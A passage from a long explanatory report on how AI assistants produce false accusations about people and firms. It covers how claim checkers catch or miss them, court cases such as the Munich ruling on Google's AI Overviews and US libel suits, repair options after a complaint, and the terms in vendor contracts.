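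The vendor is the natural company to run most of the procedure, but it depends on others for some of the parts:

| Step | Company best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out accusing claims | Integrator or API provider | The text is enough |
| Split the answer and make claims stand alone | Integrator | It knows which listing the homeowner was viewing |
| Supply evidence | Integrator and deployer | The vendor has the web pages, and the directory has addresses and company numbers |
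| Judge support | Integrator, with a bought or open checker | Any capable model can do it once it has the claim and the evidence |
| Compare repeated answers | Integrator | It can request them through the API |
| Read the model's internal signals | API provider, or an integrator that runs an open model | Customers of a closed model can't see them |
| Block, rewrite or label | Integrator, under the deployer's rules | It controls the final text |

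The cloud host could run a basic claim check against the pages in the vendor's request, but without the listing's address it might well approve the accusation.

The host's main advantage is access to the model's internal states. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from these states without asking for repeated answers, and *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a detector that uses them to score every token of an answer. Vendors that use a closed model may not even receive the probabilities it assigned to its words. Do Rosario and Atef found that OpenAI's interface does not provide them for GPT-6 Astra. A vendor can have a separate open model score the text instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty rather than the first's. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses a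 second model, but reads its internal states to detect ungrounded text, whichever model wrote it. A vendor could run that check without the host's help.

The base-model developer does not check individual answers unless it also runs the API. It can still make the vendor's job easier by training models to write sentences that name their subject and to cite the source of each claim.

Whoever runs the checker should keep each verdict with the evidence behind it. GauntletScore stores every reading of every claim, which let Hobbs and Hinson trace each of their 29,320 verdicts to the stage that decided it. With a similar record, the vendor could tell whether the fraud claim passed because the software left out the address, because the search found the wrong report or because the judging model misread it.

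## Why defamation is hard for a claim checker

A claim checker can approve a false accusation even when every part of it works as designed. It compares one statement at a time with the evidence it has, and an accusation can pass that comparison without being true. Five situations cause this kind of trouble, and any of them could arise on the directory's pages:

- An answer merges two people with the same name, as happened to the roofer.
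- True facts appear in an arrangement that implies a falsehood. "He bought the firm, and police investigated a fraud there" makes the buyer look guilty, even if the investigation ended years before the sale.
- The accusation comes from an unreliable page, such as an anonymous review written by a competitor.
- No page about the person exists. The assistant states that a newly qualified plasterer lost his last job for stealing, and nobody has ever written about him online.
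- An opinion rests on an invented fact. "This firm is best avoided because of its unpaid court fines" is a recommendation, but there are no fines.

Researchers have tested claim checkers on shared names and misleading arrangements. For unreliable pages and opinions, the best guide is a German judgment from May 2026 about Google's AI Overviews.

### Two people with one name

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gave his birth as 1936 and his death as 1970. It had merged two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known from American football who died in 1970. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) points out that Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography. The biography therefore gets a perfect FActScore, which is the share of claims that have support, even though the man it describes never existed.

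Their alternative, D-FActScore, settles who a text is about before checking whether it is true. The method first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that fits each group best and checks every claim in the group against that page alone:

D-FActScore = claims supported by the page chosen for their group ÷ all claims

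Without the firm's address, which the software added, the roofer's paragraph would score 100% if any page could support any claim. But a reader would assume that all the claims are about one firm. D-FActScore counts only pages about that firm, so the fraud claim would fail and the score would fall to 75%.

To see how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average. They gave models the five passages that best matched each name and asked for a biography. The passages came with their page titles, which often included a helpful note such as "(swimmer)". Three annotators then rated 100 biographies from each of three models:

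| | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion weights) | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 (13 billion weights) | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns, which are averages per biography, explain the fall in the scores. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made clear that they were different. Llama 2 also often drew on more than one person, but almost always presented them as one. Llama 2 copied sentences from its sources more faithfully than Tulu 2 did, so it had the better FActScore and the worse D-FActScore.

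An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to group the claims and ChatGPT to check them, found only part of the problem. For Llama 2 it measured a gap of 8.9 points between the two scores, while the human annotators measured 16.4 on the same biographies. The software counted the people in each text almost exactly as the annotators did, so its errors probably came later, when it chose a page or checked claims against that page.

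These models all date from 2023, and current ones may well be better at telling apart people who share a name. The fault in FActScore remains, because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

D-FActScore can also go wrong, because the page that fits best may belong to the wrong person. Suppose the directory's assistant had written three sentences about the other roofer's trial and one about the right roofer's opening hours. The best match for the four sentences together would be the convicted man's page, so the checker would approve everything about the trial and reject the opening hours. The directory can avoid this by starting from the address and company number of the firm whose listing the homeowner was reading, and discarding any page that doesn't match.

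### True facts that imply a falsehood

Even a checker that identifies the right person may miss how the facts about that person relate to each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a man called Mike who is violent towards Amy. She leaves him and later goes out with John. A rearranged version contains only events that happened, but it puts her outing with John first, so that she seems to have provoked the violence.

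The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 source texts, taken from television transcripts and books, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and software shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story by adding one event at a time, as if each had followed the last. Each summary got four false versions. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, only 5% to 15% were. People reviewed 200 of these stories and judged that nearly all had changed the meaning while leaving the events intact.

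A checker had to give the accurate summaries higher scores than the false ones. On the scale below, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Method | What it examines | Average | Hardest versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text at once | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Single facts and their order | 65.3 | 57.9 |

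Splitting a text into claims makes it easier to find a single wrong detail, but here it discarded the only evidence of a lie. The same model did much better when it read the whole text, but still scored poorly. A vendor that splits answers into claims should therefore also have a model read the full text of any answer that contains an accusation.

DoveScore is the method that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from lasting facts, such as a firm's address, and for the events it calculates

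event score = share of events supported × (1 − share of event pairs in the wrong order)

Suppose police investigated a fraud at a roofing firm, its bookkeeper went to prison, and only then did the present owner buy it. The assistant writes that he bought the firm, that police investigated a fraud there and that the bookkeeper went to prison. Its sources support all three events, so the answer's FActScore is 100%. But two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, because the purchase should come last. The event score is therefore 1 × (1 − 2/3), or 33%. The full score averages the event score with the share of lasting facts supported, weighted by how many events and lasting facts the text contains.

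MontageLie has limits as a guide to accusations. Its false stories are machine-written, in English and mostly about fictional characters. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so stronger models would probably score higher. The stories also aren't made only of true statements, since "this happened next" is a claim that can be false. As a precaution, the vendor could therefore instruct the assistant to give a date for every event in an accusation, so that the checker has something definite to compare.

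Dates wouldn't help with every insinuation. "He left his old firm in March. In April its accountants found £80,000 missing" could be accurate and in the right order, and readers would still suspect theft. An answer could also report that the roofer stood trial for fraud and leave out the acquittal. To catch these, a checker would have to write down the conclusion an ordinary reader would draw and test it as another claim. But it would probably also find insinuations that nobody else would see.

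### Unreliable pages, missing pages and opinions

A checker that tests only whether a source supports each claim will approve an accusation copied from a review, such as "He took my deposit and vanished". Attributing the accusation to the reviewer doesn't solve this, because "One customer reported that he kept her deposit" is true if the review exists. It passes even more easily, and the homeowner still reads the accusation. The vendor could instead limit which claims each kind of page can support. Reviews could be enough for "some customers complained about delays", while an accusation of crime would need a court record or a news report that identifies the firm.

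The checker should find nothing about someone like the plasterer and return "not supported" for both his true qualifications and the invented theft. But a search for an ordinary name usually finds other people with that name, and the checker may mistake them for him.

Chiang and Lee consider a similar case, a doctoral student in computer science who has no Wikipedia page. A checker would first have to sort the web pages by person. It might follow a link from the student's LinkedIn profile to a personal website, and from there to a list of publications. Chiang and Lee didn't test this, and they warn that some pages contain too little information to tell people apart. Court reports often contain too little as well.

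An opinion can't be true or false, so a checker that looks only for factual claims might skip it. But readers give an opinion more weight when it comes with a reason. If the checker deletes an invented reason for avoiding a firm but keeps the recommendation, a homeowner still reads that the firm is best avoided. It is safer to also remove any opinion that depends on the deleted claim.

### Google's answers about two Munich publishers

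Most of these difficulties arose together in a case that a regional court in Munich decided on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house, which runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam.

A search for both words on 20 January produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to two other companies and to subscription traps, listed the signs of the alleged scam, and told readers what to do if they received a demand for payment. On 26 January the same search produced a different text, which also began with "Yes" but claimed that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" another company with a similar name, and that unexpected bills arrived after phone calls.

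Both Overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned readers about a different company. The article did not mention the publishers, but Google listed it first among the sources. According to PPC Land, the German publishers' and booksellers' association stated in an affidavit that the publishers had no connection with the companies in the Overviews.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still produced similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later Overviews warned readers not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company, so Google's system could tell the two apart, at least after the complaint.

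The court issued a preliminary injunction that bans eight statements about the parent company and seven of the same statements about the subsidiary. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information. German law distinguishes between those who cause an infringement directly and those who only contribute to it, such as operators of ordinary search engines. Contributors have to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance, and Google argued that the publishers' complaint had not shown one. Google also said it had to dispute that the publishers had no connection with the other companies because it had no knowledge of the matter, even though its own product had generated the claim that they were connected.

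The court held Google directly responsible for several reasons. The Overviews gave newly worded answers and arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the Overviews contained statements that appeared in none of the search results, so the publishers could not sue the websites for them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

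Google had also relied on earlier rulings that search engines need not check the pages they list. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had reasoned that people need search engines to find anything online, and that an operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich court thought neither reason applied. People can search the web without AI Overviews, and Google could at least compare an Overview with the pages it draws on, without contacting anyone. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained. The Munich court left open whether this duty to check begins only with a complaint, because Google had received one.

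It also did not matter that readers could follow the links and discover the mistake. The Overviews were complete answers with no sign that they might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check them. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check it against every link.

The judgment seems to cover faithful summaries of false pages as well as invented claims. Google argued that some of the accusations came from customer reviews on other sites, but the court replied that Google had made them its own by writing new statements based on them. A vendor whose checker guarantees only that each claim has a source may therefore still be liable in Germany.

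The ruling may not stand. In June, Google said it would appeal, and the judgment was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* quotes the company as saying the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". No appeal decision seems to have appeared since. The Decoder expects Google to cite a Berlin decision of 1 June that took a milder view of AI summaries, though that case was about perfume trade marks (Beckmann, 2026, *LG Berlin II*).

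### What a comparison with the sources would have caught

The court did not decide which statements would have been stopped by comparing them with the cited pages, so the second column below is an inference from its findings about those pages and the customer reviews Google submitted. The other columns give the court's conclusions.

| Statement about the publishers | Would the comparison have caught it? | Fact or opinion | Banned? |
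|---|---|---|---|
| They commit fraud or use dubious practices, or are known for it | Probably, by testing the connection it rested on | Opinion | Yes |
| They have links with two other companies | Yes, no cited page made the connection | Fact | Yes |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Probably, since the reviews described bad service rather than unwitting subscriptions | Opinion | Yes |
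| They send bills after phone calls that never took place | Yes, if the checker noticed that the article was about another company | Fact | Yes, for the parent company |
| They often change names and web addresses | Probably, although Google pointed to forum posts about such changes | Fact | Yes |
| They demand payment from customers who have already paid | Perhaps not, because reviews may support it | Fact | Yes |
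| They don't unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Perhaps not, for the same reason | Fact | Yes |
| Nobody can reach them by phone, and they ignore letters | Perhaps not, for the same reason | Fact | Yes |
| They work with a debt collection company | Unclear | Fact | No |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Unclear | At most an opinion formed by readers | No |

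A comparison would have been most useful for catching the invented connection and the claim about bills after phone calls, but even these checks depend on getting the names right. If a checker had accepted the claim that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" the other company, it could have treated the law firm's article as evidence about the publisher and approved the rest. It should test any claim about identity before using it to judge other claims. The Overview also misspelled the subsidiary's publishing name, GeraMond, as "GeraMont", so software that looked for exact matches might not have identified whom the accusation concerned.

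The complaints about payment, digital content and customer service are harder for a claim checker. Anonymous reviews may well have supported them, and a checker that tests for groundedness would then have let them through. Because the statements could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, German law required Google to prove they were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. The court observed that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the statements in any way.

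A checker can prevent this kind of harm without catching every false statement, provided the software holds back the whole answer when one accusation fails the check. GauntletScore's average recall was 77%. If a checker had that chance of catching each of the eight banned statements, and its mistakes were independent, it would catch all eight only about 12% of the time. But if it could recognise only the invented connection and the phone bills, at the same 77% each, it would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. Checkers' mistakes tend to overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower, but holding back the whole Overview would still have been much safer than deleting single sentences.

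Deleting sentences would have worked especially badly for the opinions. The accusation of dubious practices was unlawful because it rested mainly on the false connection with the other companies. The court gave less weight than usual to Google's freedom to express this opinion, because an algorithm had produced it rather than a person with a conviction. If Google had removed the false connection and kept the opinion, readers would still have seen a warning about a scam. Yet the edited Overview might have been easier to defend in court, because the Federal Court of Justice has sometimes allowed harsh criticism that comes with no reasons. The Munich court didn't need to decide whether that would apply here.

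### Two claims that failed

The court refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, but it didn't rule that the claim was true. It considered working with a debt collector too ordinary to harm their reputation much, so the burden of proving the claim false stayed with the publishers, and their affidavit didn't mention the subject.

The publishers also lost on the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because LG München I found that neither Overview contained it. This is puzzling, because the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning readers about a known scam that sells subscriptions and collects debts in a dubious way. The court may have thought it mattered that the warning describes a scam rather than the publishers, but it did not explain this. A checker that splits text into claims would also have to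 decide whom a sentence accuses and of what.

In rejecting this claim, the court restated a rule that also applies to insinuations like the one about the missing £80,000. Under German law, a meaning that readers infer can be unlawful only if it is a factual claim and they could draw no other conclusion from the text. Otherwise, writers would have to anticipate and deny everything a reader might infer. A vendor could use this rule to limit false alarms by having its checker test only conclusions that readers cannot avoid drawing. Many insinuations would then get through, including some that would lose a roofer work.

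The judgment also shows why a defamation benchmark would be hard to build. The names that Chiang and Lee collected and the stories in MontageLie are labelled for whether a text matches its sources, not for whether a court would ban it. Legal labels would need to record whom a statement identifies, whether it is a fact or an opinion, how much damage it does and who has to prove it. Even then, a banned statement would not always be false. The court treated the claim about unanswered phones as untrue because Google couldn't prove it, without anyone having to establish how often the publishers answer the phone.

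## Correcting a false statement after a complaint

The roofer knows that he and the man in the news report are different people, which the claim checker couldn't determine. His complaint can expose a mistake that every earlier check missed. Whether it prevents the next false answer depends on which company receives it and what that company changes.

### From the roofer to the developer

The roofer will probably write to the directory, because its name is on the page. The directory can switch off the assistant on his listing the same day, but it can't find the cause alone, because only the vendor is likely to have a record of the question, the four web pages and the answer. The vendor can exclude the news report, change its software or add a filter. The cloud host and the developer will hear about the complaint only if the vendor forwards it, and the vendor has little reason to do that once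 the directory is satisfied.

In the roofer's case this may not matter much, because the false statement came from a web page and not from the model's memory. Other vendors need the warning more than the developer does, since an insurance website with a different vendor could find the same news report and make the same mistake. In the plasterer's case the developer matters most, because a model generated the false theft claim and any product built on that model might generate it again.

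Someone also has to establish what the assistant wrote. The roofer has no transcript, and repeating the homeowner's question may not reproduce the answer. When the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements about him, Google replied that it couldn't replicate many of his prompts in its consumer products, according to Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*. A failed attempt to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If one answer in ten contains the accusation, five attempts will all miss it 59% of the time. The vendor's log is more reliable, provided the complaint arrives before the vendor deletes the log.

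The directory must then decide whether the complaint is justified. It can't remove every accusation on request, because three out of four in the earlier example were true, and guilty owners have as much reason to complain as innocent ones. The roofer can settle the matter by providing an address and company number that don't match the report. The plasterer can't prove that he never stole anything, but he shouldn't have to if the vendor looks for a source and finds none.

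### Why the claim comes back

Suppose the vendor adds "The owner was convicted of fraud in 2019" to a list of banned sentences. This would work for a website that had published a false article, but the assistant writes a new answer each time. The next homeowner may read that the owner "has a fraud conviction from 2019", and another that he "went to prison for swindling customers", and the list would block neither sentence. In the same way, Google's search still produced similar text about the Munich publishers eight days after they complained.

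Removing the news report works better, because every version of the accusation depended on it. But another newspaper may have covered the trial, or a forum post may quote the first report, and then the accusation becomes rarer without disappearing. If twenty homeowners a month ask about the firm, that makes 240 answers a year. When a share p of them still contains the accusation, the chance that at least one homeowner reads it within the year is 1 − (1 − p)²⁴⁰:

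| Answers that still contain the accusation | Expected number in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 24 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 | 21% |

The vendor should therefore test a repair thoroughly before telling the roofer it has worked. As with tests before launch, it needs about 300 clean answers to show that a failure rate of 1 in 100 is unlikely. The test questions should vary too, because "Has he ever been in trouble?" may make the search return pages that "Is this firm trustworthy?" did not.

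### Keene v. Google

James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews made false statements about him for well over a year after he first complained. Keene is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, and his story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) gives an account of the amended complaint he filed on 14 October 2026. These are his allegations, which no court has yet tested:

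| Date | What Keene alleges |
|---|---|
| 24 to 30 May 2025 | Google stated that he was serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, whose article did not contain this. It later added that he had murdered three women |
| 27 and 31 May 2025 | He complained to Google |
| After 27 June 2025 | He complained again |
| 15 June 2026 | An AI Overview stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
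| 8 July 2026 | Another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | Another called him a former drug "kingpin" |
| 28 September 2026 | Another stated that he had received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin. He also alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

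If the allegations are accurate, the statement of June 2026 repeats the life sentence from May 2025 and adds a prison. A ban on the original wording would have missed it. The later statements make different accusations, so even a filter that recognised the life sentence in any wording would have let them through. The cause may be confusion between Keene and the criminals in his story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a similar case, in which a chatbot called a long-serving court reporter a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he had covered.

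It is not known what Google changed after Keene's complaints, so it is unclear whether a repair failed or Google never made one. The case does suggest that involving fewer companies isn't enough to ensure a false statement is corrected. Google controls every layer of AI Overviews, so no other company could have failed to forward Keene's complaints.

In September 2026 Judge Thomas M. Durkin, of the federal court in northern Illinois, allowed part of the case to proceed. Google had argued that AI Overviews are not statements of fact, because a disclaimer warns that AI "may include mistakes". Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports the same argument from a brief Google filed in January, apparently in this case. Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and he could not resolve that so early in the case. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene counts as a limited public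 figure and must prove actual malice. His complaints to Google are therefore central, because they may show that Google knew the statements were false. As of mid-October, Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

A person may also have to complain to several companies. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff, Grybniak, alleges that Google's AI and xAI's Grok both continued to make false statements about him after he had notified each company. One of Grok's answers attributed an accusation to the SEC, the American securities regulator, and to a federal court ruling. According to Reason, the attribution to the SEC seems true but the one to the court seems wrong, so a good correction would have to remove only the reference to the court.

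### Blocking a name

OpenAI has used a much blunter fix, which was to stop ChatGPT with an error message when certain names came up. Users discovered this in late 2024. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza.

Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements and put a hard-coded filter on his name. ChatGPT also linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened, and cited a newspaper article as evidence. Willison (2024) notes that many of the people on the list had complained about defamation by ChatGPT, though this doesn't explain every name.

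An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database explains that the filter acted on the model's output before the user received it. That would account for a test in 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, in which the chat ended when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Only the answer would have contained the name in its usual order.

The block was fast and hard to evade, but it also removed everything true about these people, including Hood's part in exposing the bribery, and affected anyone who shared their names. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the filter was for. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* warned of disruption for people with common names, such as teachers and developers. For example, a teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. It is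 unknown how many people had such trouble. OpenAI later unblocked David Mayer, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other names still didn't work.

According to Willison, the block applied only to the consumer ChatGPT apps, not to OpenAI's API. A business that used OpenAI's models through the API could therefore still serve a customer called David Faber. But its assistant could also repeat the bribery story about Hood, and the business might never have learned that he had complained.

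Blocking by name would work particularly poorly for the directory because the two roofing firms have nearly the same name. A loose match would stop the assistant from discussing the convicted man's firm, where a warning would be accurate. An exact match would miss misspellings and phrases such as "the owner of this firm". If the filter ends the chat whenever a blocked name appears, a dishonest firm could also hide such a name on its own website to stop assistants from summarising the page. Blocking by company number avoids all three problems.

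### Correcting the model itself

OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't simply correct what a model produces about a person. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, noyb had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct data. heise online reports that OpenAI offered only to block certain prompts.

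noyb's next case was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, and it mixed this invention with real details that identified him. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) went to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. Holmen wanted the authority to fine OpenAI, as BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports.

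The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Claimants don't have to show damage to their reputation, so the rule can cover a wrong birthday as well as a false claim that someone committed murder. It protects people rather than companies, so the roofer could use it for the statement about his own conviction, but his limited company could not.

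It is unclear how either complaint ended. When Holmen complained, Poland's data protection authority had still not decided another complaint about ChatGPT after investigating it for 18 months, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025).

By that time ChatGPT no longer produced the murder story. According to heise online, noyb explained that ChatGPT could now search the web and based its answer on what it found. A product that used the same model without web search might still have invented something about Holmen. But the change suggests a simple fix for the plasterer. If the directory publishes an accurate page about him and its assistant reads that page, the model should be less likely to guess.

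Changing the model is harder because it has no entry for Holmen that a developer could edit. Its learned information is spread across billions of weights, and it probably pieced the murder story together from patterns in other text. The developer could train the model further so that it declines to answer questions about Holmen, or use *model editing*, which alters selected weights to change a model's output on one subject. Either method might work for one wording of a question and fail for another, or change answers about other people, so the developer would have to test for both problems. The fix would reach only products whose vendors adopt the new version.

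### Choosing a repair

These are rough estimates for the directory's assistant, not measurements:

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the name | Minutes | One product | Good for the exact name | Removes true statements and affects people with the same name |
| Block the claim in any wording | Days, if the vendor already has a claim checker | One product, or more if the host runs the block | Good for that claim, useless for new ones | May remove a correction or later news |
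| Drop the source | Minutes | Every product that uses the vendor's search | Lasts until another page repeats the story | Loses what the source correctly reports about someone else |
| Change the instructions | Hours, plus testing | Every answer written under those instructions | Uncertain, since the model may ignore them or change | May make other answers too cautious |
| Retrain or edit the model | Weeks or months | Every product that adopts the new version | Unknown until tested | May alter unrelated answers |

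To block a false claim in any wording, the vendor stores it with the firm's company number. Whenever the assistant writes about that firm, a claim checker tests whether the answer implies the stored claim. The vendor can make this check very strict because it runs on only about 240 answers a year. The check should still let the assistant distinguish the roofer from the convicted man if a homeowner asks about the conviction. The assistant should not add that correction to every answer, because doing so would introduce the accusation to people who had never heard it. The vendor should also review the block from time to time in case the facts change.

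Repairs work much better in combination. Suppose half of the 240 answers would repeat the accusation if the vendor did nothing. A claim block that catches 90% of these would let 12 through each year. Dropping the news report instead might leave one answer in 50 repeating the accusation, or about five a year. If the vendor made both repairs and their failures were unrelated, about one false accusation would get through every two years.

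Blocking a single name or claim doesn't help other roofers whom the assistant has confused with someone else but who haven't found out. After one justified complaint, the vendor should search its stored answers for other accusations whose source gives a different address from the accused firm's. It can then require the addresses to match before the assistant repeats an accusation against any firm, which also protects people who will never complain.

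### Copies that no complaint can reach

Starbuck's lawsuit covers Gemma, one of Google's open models, as well as its Bard and Gemini chatbots. In response, Google pointed out that Gemma is distinct from the Gemini app. The difference matters for correcting a false statement because Google can change the app for all its users at once, but it can't replace the copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded.

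If a business uses one of these copies in a public product, the roofer can complain to that business. If someone runs a copy on a laptop, the only person to notify is the one reading the answer. A developer could publish a list of disputed claims for anyone running the model to use as a filter. But a readable list would repeat every accusation it was supposed to suppress, and a coded list that matched only exact text would miss new wordings. The developer also couldn't make anyone use the list.

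Open copies of a model make it more important to reduce false statements during training, before release. They matter less for an error like the roofer's, because the vendor can change what its search returns even if nobody can change the model.

### Acting on notice or checking beforehand

A duty that begins only after a complaint appeals to companies because they need to investigate only the statements that someone disputes. UTS (2026) explains that search engines in Europe have this protection, but the Munich court refused to extend it to Google's AI summaries.

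American defamation law treats notice differently, as evidence of fault. In a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, a Georgia court rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it made mistakes. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, in the court's view, accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable without fault. The court also considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its many warnings to users. The ruling leaves room for a narrower argument that a vendor is careless if it publishes a conviction without comparing addresses when that would be easy to do.

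A company that keeps publishing a false statement after a specific complaint is in a weaker position. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), the complaint in Starbuck's lawsuit, alleges that Google spread falsehoods about him for nearly two years. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, commented that continuing to publish after executives and lawyers knew the statements were false might be enough to show actual malice. Google says most of his examples came from Bard errors that it dealt with in 2023. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss, without deciding whether the allegations are true (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

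Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises plaintiffs to collect proof that an error recurred and that the company had notice. The Volokh Conspiracy, however, distinguishes readers who might have believed the statements about Starbuck from people who already knew they were false and were investigating. If the roofer asks the assistant about himself fifty times, he may show that the fault persists, but not that it deceived anyone else.

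The main weakness of a notice-based duty is that it depends on the victim finding out about the false statement. Anyone can search the web for a false article about themselves, but the homeowner's answer appeared once, on one person's screen. Suppose the directory gives 50,000 answers a month. At the earlier rates, 500 contain a false accusation and 1,500 a true one. If one in a hundred of the falsely accused finds out and complains, the directory receives five justified complaints and no notice of the other 495 false accusations.

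A claim checker with GauntletScore's average rates would catch 385 of the 500 false accusations before anyone read them. It would also wrongly flag 270 of the 1,500 true accusations, so a duty to check beforehand would hurt homeowners unless a person reviews the flags. Waiting for a complaint seems reasonable for opening hours and founding dates, where mistakes do little harm and the firm can easily spot them. It doesn't seem reasonable for accusations of crime, because most victims would never know they had something to complain about.

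## Duties set by contract and regulation, and what they leave unowned

If accusations of crime need checking before anyone reads them, some company has to do it. The vendor's contract with its API provider assigns the job to the vendor, but only in very general terms. The EU's AI Act, the most relevant regulation, probably doesn't assign it to anyone in a case like the roofer's.

### Who must check the output

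The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate, and does not promise that any answer will be accurate. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must likewise decide whether the answers suit its product and whether a person should review them first. The customer must also warn its users that factual statements may be false and that users should check them independently.

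Suppose the vendor buys its model directly from Anthropic. Under Anthropic's terms, the vendor's "users" include both its customers and the people who use those customers' products, so it has to warn the directory and the homeowner. But the directory controls the page and never agreed to those terms, so the vendor has to show the warning inside the assistant's window or put the same duty into its contract with the directory. Either way, the warning does little to protect the roofer, because a careful homeowner could look up the court records but would find it much easier to hire someone else.

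Microsoft is more specific about methods. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business AI services requires customers to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, test their products thoroughly and continuously, and arrange appropriate human oversight. They must also give users a way to report problems and respond reasonably to reports. The roofer isn't a user, so a vendor could arguably meet this requirement with a report button that appears only inside the chat. The code also bans customers from using the services to create defamation, but Microsoft's standard filters aren't designed to detect it, so the vendor has to prevent it without their help.

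None of these terms specifies how many test questions to ask. "Thoroughly" could mean 100 or 3,000, and a vendor that asked only 100 could still believe it had met the contract. Microsoft also describes responsibility for model design, tuning and integration on its Azure AI platform as shared with the customer, but that doesn't settle which of them should notice that an assistant has merged information about two roofers.

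### What the indemnities cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer business customers an *indemnity* for their models' output, which is a promise to cover the customer's costs if a third party makes a claim against the customer. All four limit it to claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. The table compares the conditions in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's terms and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Google's conditions are taken from an explanation by Google Cloud and a contract clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

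| | Safeguards the customer must use | Some cases without cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any relevant citation, filtering and safety features | The customer changed the output or combined it with another company's product |
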